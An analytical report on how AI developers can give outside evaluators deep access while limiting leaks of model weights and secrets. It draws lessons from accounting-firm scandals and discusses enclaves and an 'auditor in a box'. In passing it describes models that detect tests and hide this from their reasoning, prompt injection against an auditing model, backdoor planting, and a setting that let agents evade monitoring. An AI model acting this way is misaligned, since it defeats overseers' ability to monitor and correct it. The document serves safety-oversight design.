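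Evaluators fund their work in different ways. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing and lends it devices and desks. A developer gave METR the credits that were stolen. Apollo, which announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, generally charges the companies it works for the market price, as accounting firms do. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. It also excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

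Accenture is the evaluator most like the Big Four. The consulting firm is Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, and Anthropic pays it. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. If an Accenture evaluator learned that a much better Claude model was due in March and told a colleague in consulting, the colleague could use that to advise clients about when to buy. There is no sign that this has happened, but it would be close to what PwC did. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

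OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The main readers of its work will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. These ties threaten Goodfire's independence more than OpenAI's secrets. Other developers who hire Goodfire might reasonably worry about who will own it next year.

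Individual evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Developers would like to hire people who can find dangerous behaviour in frontier models. An evaluator who has seen one developer's training methods could be much more valuable to a rival, and she knows this when she applies. The PCAOB's inspectors were in a similar position with KPMG. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include them. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict but not the one created by the prospect of a job with a developer.

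A leak for a cause seems more likely at an AI auditor than at an accounting firm. Many people become evaluators because they think AI could do enormous harm. Transluce's staff may find something frightening in an OpenAI model that only OpenAI uses. Their agreement forbids them to publish it, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive their full findings. An evaluator who thought the committee was ignoring a serious danger would have a far better reason to go to a newspaper than Charles Littlejohn had when he leaked rich people's tax returns. Some readers would think she was right, but the developer would still consider it a leak and would probably show the next evaluator less.

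### The case that leaks are manageable

Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that developers can probably manage the risk. They propose technical limits on what evaluators can copy or see, non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and supervised reading rooms. Other industries use all of these. They add that developers often give evaluators access when no law requires it, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the risks.

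Their discussion of security risks gives no rate, and although "unlikely" may well be true of any one evaluator in any one year, small risks add up over many people and several years. The comparison with other industries is less comforting than they suggest, because Collins and the PCAOB's inspectors broke their promises of confidentiality and Littlejohn got around the IRS's monitoring. Limits on what a person can see or copy are more promising because they don't depend on that person keeping their word.

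The argument from voluntary access was reasonable in January 2026, when evaluators usually got a few days and couldn't see a model's internals. It is weaker for deeper access, because developers have since granted that after a series of alarming incidents and under political pressure, so their consent partly reflects the consequences they would have faced for refusing. Developers also disagree about the risk. After working with METR for a year, Anthropic gave it nearly the access an employee has, which is decent evidence that a company with a great deal to lose considers the risk acceptable. OpenAI screens assessors and limits whom they can talk to, and it may be worried about leaks, criticism or both.

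Charnock and colleagues also mention a risk that none of these safeguards handles well. Someone who evaluates several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Suppose a METR researcher who has studied OpenAI's training runs later works at Anthropic, alongside engineers whom the company has encouraged to talk to her as a colleague. If one of them describes an idea that she has already seen fail at OpenAI, she can reveal that it failed just by showing little interest, even if she says nothing improper.

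## Which safeguards would have stopped these leaks

Some of the secrets in these cases were small enough to remember. Peter-John Collins's most useful one was the start date of a tax law, and Thomas Flanagan needed to know only that Walgreens had earned 40 cents a share. Others were far too big to memorize. Charles Littlejohn took thousands of people's tax records, and Brian Sweet left the PCAOB with a hard drive of its files. Limits on copying can work well against leaks like Littlejohn's but do very little against leaks like Collins's. AI developers have both kinds of secret. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can fill a hard drive, but an auditor could easily remember that an experiment failed.

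The table gives a guess at what each safeguard would have done in each case, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of these guesses. "Stopped part" means that the safeguard would have prevented some of the leaks, and "shortened" means that the secret's owner or the authorities would probably have found out sooner.

| Safeguard | PwC Australia | KPMG Australia | PCAOB lists | London, Flanagan and Dikshit | Littlejohn |
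|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed undertakings | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Ethical wall or separate teams | Shortened | Possibly stopped | Stopped part | Stopped one tip | No effect |
| Ban on selling other services | Stopped | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Waiting period before job moves | No effect | No effect | Stopped part | No effect | No effect |
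| Duty to tell the owner promptly | Shortened | Shortened | Shortened | No effect | No effect |
| Complaint channel outside the firm | No effect | Shortened | Possibly shortened | No effect | No effect |
| Penalties on the firm | Probably no effect | No effect | Probably no effect | No effect | No effect |
| Access logs that someone reviews | No effect | Shortened | Shortened | No effect | No effect |
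| Reading without taking copies | Stopped part | Stopped | Stopped part | No effect | Stopped |

### Rules for people and firms

Collins signed three undertakings, which are personal promises to keep particular information secret, and leaked anyway. Staff at the PCAOB and Deloitte had to confirm that they were following the rules, but this didn't stop Sweet, Wada or Flanagan.

Confidentiality undertakings are more useful as evidence after a leak. In 2017 PwC's lawyers let Collins off without finding the two undertakings he had already signed for the Treasury. If PwC had kept a register of undertakings, the leak might have come out years earlier. An AI auditor could keep such a register and also record which developers' secrets each employee has seen.

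An ethical wall would probably not have stopped Collins, because he both advised the Treasury and ran the team that sold international tax advice, which put him on both sides of the wall. But with a wall in place, the colleagues who received his emails would have known that they should not have the Treasury's plans, and one of them might have objected.

Access controls on Lendlease's files might have prevented the leak at KPMG Australia, because the partner who opened them apparently had no authority to do so. But the controls would have had to keep him out even though the firm's chief operating officer had told him to bring Lendlease's scorecard to the Westpac team.

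At the PCAOB, Jeffrey Wada could allegedly still open the database of KPMG inspections after he moved to a team that inspected another firm. Revoking his access on the day he moved would probably have prevented his leaks, but not those of Sweet, whose job was to inspect KPMG. An information barrier inside KPMG might also have kept news of a takeover involving one client from Scott London, who apparently hadn't worked on that client's audit.

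A ban on selling other services would have stopped PwC's leak. If the Treasury had barred the firms it consulted from selling advice on the same law, Collins's colleagues would have had little use for the start date. But the Treasury would have lost some of its best-informed advisers. The ban would not have helped at KPMG Australia, where the partners were trying to win another audit. For AI auditors, it would rule out arrangements like Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic. But the conflict most evaluators have is that they work for competing developers, such as OpenAI in the spring and Google in the autumn, and the ban would not stop that.

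Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). A one-year wait at the PCAOB would have made Sweet's 2015 list useless, but it would not have prevented Wada's first leak. Waiting periods also do less to protect criticisms of an audit, which stay useful longer than a list of inspections. Even with a one-year wait, Sweet could have started at KPMG in April 2016, the month he sent a colleague the PCAOB's criticisms of another firm's audit of a Spanish bank.

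Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should wait before joining the developer they assessed or one of its competitors. They note that this rule could make an evaluator less of a risk than the developer's own engineers, who may be free to go straight to a rival. The comparison is fair, but an evaluator may know the current secrets of several companies, while an engineer usually knows those of only one.

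A duty to promptly tell the information's owner would have helped in all three cases involving firms. The head of KPMG's American audit business knew about the leak roughly a year before the firm reported it. KPMG Australia took nearly two years to tell Lendlease about the complaint. PwC's lawyers had questioned Collins more than five years before the public heard of his leak.

The engagement terms could include such a duty, with a deadline of perhaps three days, but its usefulness depends heavily on when the three days start. If they start only once a breach is proven, KPMG Australia's would not have started until December 2025 at the earliest, because its first investigation found nothing. A credible complaint is a better trigger, even though some owners will then hear about leaks that never happened. A deadline doesn't help when the firm itself is unaware of the leak, as with London and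 Flanagan.

KPMG's Australian whistleblower wrote to ASIC, but ASIC had no publicly known formal investigation until 2026, and the law may not have protected all of his disclosures. A useful outside channel needs legal protection for the people who use it and staff who can demand documents. With both, the channel's staff might have found in 2024 what KPMG's own lawyers found two years later. In the American case, the subordinate who told the head of audit about the inspection secrets and saw nothing happen might have used such a channel. It would not have helped with the traders, because their colleagues had nothing to report.

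Another reason AI auditors need an outside channel is that their staff may feel obliged to expose a developer. Charnock and colleagues propose that an evaluator report a serious danger first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if nothing happens, and in exceptional cases to a government. The confidentiality terms would allow this, and neither the developer nor the evaluator's employer could retaliate. They concede that the government step may be hard to arrange while developers take part voluntarily. A person who can get an official to act has less reason to call a newspaper. Littlejohn would probably have called one anyway, because he wanted the public to see the tax returns and no official could have published them.

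PwC's fine was tiny compared with the revenue from its sales campaign, but a much larger fine might not have deterred the partners either. Even if the fine were ten times the revenue, they would expect a leak to lose money only if they thought their chance of getting caught was above 10 per cent.

The threat of heavy penalties does not always prevent leaks. KPMG Australia's partners prepared the Westpac bid with Lendlease's scorecard on 10 October 2023, five months after Parliament published PwC's emails and three months after PwC agreed to sell its government business for A$1. Heavy penalties also give firms a reason to hide leaks, so it would make sense to fine a firm that hides a leak many times more than one that reports it within days. Penalties may still persuade firms to spend more on vetting and monitoring, and we can't tell from these cases how many leaks that has already prevented.

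### Limits on what people can see and copy

The natural way for an AI auditor to build an ethical wall is to assign a separate team to each developer, so that fewer people know each company's secrets. The auditor could also make people wait before they change teams, but qualified evaluators are scarce and a waiting period would leave some of them idle.

Access logs record who opened which file and when, but they help only if somebody reads them. At KPMG Australia, a reviewer could have seen a partner opening board papers without authority about two months before the Westpac meeting. A PCAOB manager could have seen Wada looking at inspections of a firm he no longer inspected. Logs are less useful against people who are authorized to see the information, such as Flanagan, who received clients' draft results by email as part of his job. Littlejohn evaded the IRS's existing monitoring. Charnock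 and colleagues suggest comparing what evaluators do on a developer's systems with the agreed scope of their review. That should catch some snooping, but an honest evaluator who follows an unexpected lead will look much the same in the log.

A stricter option is to let people read the secrets only on the owner's premises and equipment, and take nothing away. Charnock and colleagues found several precedents. In some American patent lawsuits, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer, and nobody may remove a copy. European Central Bank inspectors get a lockable room at the bank they inspect and read-only access to its systems. An AI developer could lend evaluators laptops and have a lawyer check their notes before the notes leave the building.

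This rule would have kept Lendlease's papers off the screen at KPMG and out of Eileen Hoggett's locker. It would have prevented Sweet from leaving with his hard drive, and it would have stopped Littlejohn if his work computer had been unable to reach a private website. But it would not have stopped Wada, who read his list out over the phone, or Collins, who would have remembered a January start date without any paper.

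Financial auditors couldn't work entirely this way, because they have to keep the evidence behind their opinions. But auditing a property company doesn't require seeing the client's ranking of rival auditors, so Lendlease could have protected the scorecard by keeping it out of any folder its auditor could open.

Working on the premises also exposes evaluators to more secrets. They may overhear conversations or notice systems unrelated to their review, and employees may tell an evaluator they see every day more than they would put in a formal answer.

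### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Developers also need to decide which safeguards to require for each kind of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to match the two in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They held three workshops and heard from 39 experts, some from AI developers. Google supported the project.

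The result is a matrix with types of access down the side and risks across the top. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, a medium rating means the access helps, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with dashes where a risk was judged not to apply.

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the job |
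|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read the output | Medium | Low | – | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | – | High | – |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | – | High | Medium | High |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | High | – |
| See evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Use the computers that run it | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

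Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model the most dangerous kind of access overall, because someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Access to evaluation results is among the least dangerous, but it carries a high risk of accidental exposure. METR had a similar near miss when its open database turned out to contain outputs from sensitive models.

They list controls for each risk and say whether the developer is responsible for them or shares responsibility with the evaluator. Against stolen passwords and keys, for instance, they recommend physical security keys and contracts that require notice of any breach. Credentials should also expire automatically. A thief used a key taken from METR to spend the developer's credits for three weeks, which he could not have done if the key had expired after one.

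They describe the ratings as indicative and want data from real evaluations to replace expert opinion. The ratings show how much an attacker could do with each kind of access, not how often anyone will try. All the access types concern the model, its data or the computers it runs on. None covers a conversation with an engineer or a plan to release a model in March, so this matrix would not have helped the Treasury with Collins.

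### Measuring a model inside protected hardware

An evaluator may need to look at a model's internals to find out whether it is hiding an ability, but the developer will worry about what she could take away. Charnock and colleagues warned in their January paper on external access that someone with full access to a model's internal signals might be able to recover parts of the model or even its weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a sealed computer that lets the evaluator take measurements but not copy the model.

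The seal is a secure enclave, an area of the computer that the chip protects. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages with signatures that nobody can forge. When the enclave starts, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave. The developer and the evaluator each compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on, and send in their data only if the two match.

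The ICML design adds an interface through which the evaluator can request measurements of the running model but not its weights, and a filter that controls what leaves the enclave. Suppose the evaluator suspects that a model behaves better when it detects a test. She could send in 1,000 prompts, half of them disguised as ordinary work, and ask how strongly the model's internal signals indicate that it has detected a test. She would get 1,000 scores, and the raw signals would stay inside the enclave.

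A limit on how much data can leave protects the weights well because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the filter let out one megabyte a day, copying the model would take about 2,700 years. Size limits protect small secrets badly. The number of layers in the model fits in a single byte, and a size limit would have done little to protect Collins's date.

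According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but the measuring interface is only a design and still has to be built and tested. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes working with the think tank Pour Demain on a similar system that would let an auditor record a model's internal signals and alter them to see what changes. This account is a vendor's blog post, so it is weak evidence that the system would work on a frontier model.

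The evidence for the hardware alone is better. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the non-profit OpenMined with Anthropic and the British AI institute. It used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so there were no secrets to protect. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which both sides had something to protect. Google put one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave on a single Nvidia chip, and AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, tested it with prompts that no model had processed before. The set-up kept the weights from AVERI and was meant to keep the prompts from Google, which might otherwise have trained on them. But AVERI judged only the model's answers and did not measure its internals, so the pilot did not test the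 ICML design.

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signs and verifies the report on the software. Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, but AVERI agreed to go ahead. AVERI therefore had to trust Google much more than the word "cryptographic" might suggest. Trask and colleagues, about half of whom work at Google, disclose all of this and say they want to fix it.

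Larger models need many chips working together, which the pilot did not attempt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it is unclear how well current enclaves would resist a determined attacker, and that developers may need new chips. Computing time is less of an obstacle, since the enclave adds less than 5 per cent to it. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews took more effort. That may partly explain the gap that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

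### The auditor in a box

An enclave can also contain the auditor. In a proposal called "the auditor in a box", a language model inside the enclave reads the secrets and releases only the kind of answer both sides have agreed to.

Suppose an evaluator wants to check every week that a developer is not training its models on their own chains of thought, which could teach them to hide their reasoning. The two sides write and sign a plan that sets out the data, each step of the computation, the question and the permitted answers. They check the enclave's software fingerprint. The developer then encrypts its training records so that only the enclave can read them, and sends them in. The language model reads the records and answers the question, and an ordinary program then releases a single yes or no. That program follows fixed rules, so it cannot release anything longer even if someone has tricked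 the language model.

If the box wrongly accuses a developer, the developer can appeal by correcting an error in the records or by proposing another question whose answer would clear them. A public log records every appeal, including failed ones, so that a developer can't quietly keep trying until one works.

There is a serious danger that the developer could trick the language model. Both sides must be able to inspect the model, so the developer can practise on its own copy until it finds hidden instructions that produce the answer it wants. The designers suggest choosing among several models at random and letting each side add its own secret filter. These defences sound sensible but haven't been tested against a hostile developer.

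The designers have built a demonstration that runs sample plans on real enclave hardware. In one plan, a company learns what share of a user's chats are about work and nothing else about the chats. But anyone can sign in as either party, so the demonstration is not yet safe for real secrets.

The box also can't detect whether the developer has left anything out. A developer could submit the records of a harmless training run and withhold those of another. The designers propose a human evaluator who has access to the company's systems, decides which questions are worth asking, and returns regularly to check that the box is still connected to the real data. The box could reduce how much she needs to read between visits and how many colleagues need to read it with her, but she would still have to know the company well enough to notice what was missing.

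### What evaluators learn by talking

Neither enclave proposal protects what an evaluator learns in interviews, which are often where she learns the most. Charnock and colleagues argue that the engineers who run safety systems know things that nobody has written down, including where they think the gaps are. But an engineer who explains why a monitor misses certain behaviour may have to explain how the company trains its models. The Treasury had the same problem with Collins, because it had to tell him its plans to get his opinion of them.

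A developer could send a lawyer to every interview, but then its employees would probably say less. It could limit interviews to a few evaluators who work for no other developer. That would protect its secrets better, but those evaluators couldn't compare its practices with those of other developers.

Interviews also produce notes, which a court can demand. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An evaluator can promise to warn the developer and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but the court may refuse.

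### Using secrecy to hide bad findings

The main objection to these safeguards is that developers could use them to hide embarrassing findings. The accounting firms gave reason to worry about this. KPMG Australia refused to show Lendlease the investigations into the leak of Lendlease's own papers, and PwC International still withholds the Linklaters report. A developer that checks evaluators' notes, chooses whom they may interview and edits their reports could also withhold findings without breaking any rule.

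AI evaluators have already accepted terms that restrict what they can publish. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the scope and terms, according to Charnock and colleagues. METR didn't need the developers' approval to publish its report on four of them, but it left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers couldn't tell which conclusions were missing some of their evidence.

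Tight limits on access can also make the audit worse. Apollo Research (2026) argues that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, sometimes without writing this in their chains of thought, and that evaluators need access to the models' internals to correct for it. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from more access, but the problem is real. During METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic, its evaluator found that changing one setting could make Anthropic's monitoring miss the company's own AI agents. METR said the flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an auditor who received only yes-or-no answers from a sealed system would not have found it.

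Charnock and colleagues think that banning evaluators from taking copies away could make developers comfortable with giving them fairly open access on site. This is persuasive for weights, training data and other secrets too big to remember, but less so for a failed experiment or a release date, which an evaluator can remember without a copy.

Another reply is to limit what developers may cut from audit reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes letting developers remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material and other companies' secrets, but not findings merely because they look bad. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators should keep control of the text and state whether a cut affects their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, even when the public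 gets a shorter one.

These rules would prevent the crudest censorship, but some findings are both embarrassing and dangerous to publish. For example, a company could honestly call a report security-sensitive if it explained how to evade the company's monitoring. Delaying publication until the company has fixed the problem would often be enough. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one of the gaps that METR found, and after that there was much less reason to keep it secret. When a fix takes months, someone other than the developer should decide how long the public waits. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators publish unresolved disagreements, so readers would at least know that something is missing.

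The objection is a strong argument against letting developers veto an evaluator's conclusions, but a much weaker one against restricting access to the confidential material behind them. For example, people could learn that KPMG had misused Lendlease's board papers without having a copy of the papers.

### Sharing an auditor

Whether developers should share one auditor or each have their own is undecided. A shared auditor could afford better security and one well-built enclave, and its staff could notice when one company's safeguards fall behind the others'. But thieves would need to break into only one target, and the auditor's staff could carry know-how between rivals.

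Separate auditors avoid some of this, but they require more specialists, who are scarce, and a developer might look for the most lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to discourage that, and suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has enough expertise. Consortia combine specialists from several organisations but also spread the secrets across those organisations' computers.

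Rotating evaluators every year or two makes them less likely to become too friendly with the developer, but each rotation adds people who know the developer's secrets.

Much depends on whether a shared auditor can keep its teams apart, which developers could test before they commit to using one. With the agreement of the auditor's management, a developer could give one team a harmless false detail, such as an invented codename, and see whether anyone on another team mentions it.
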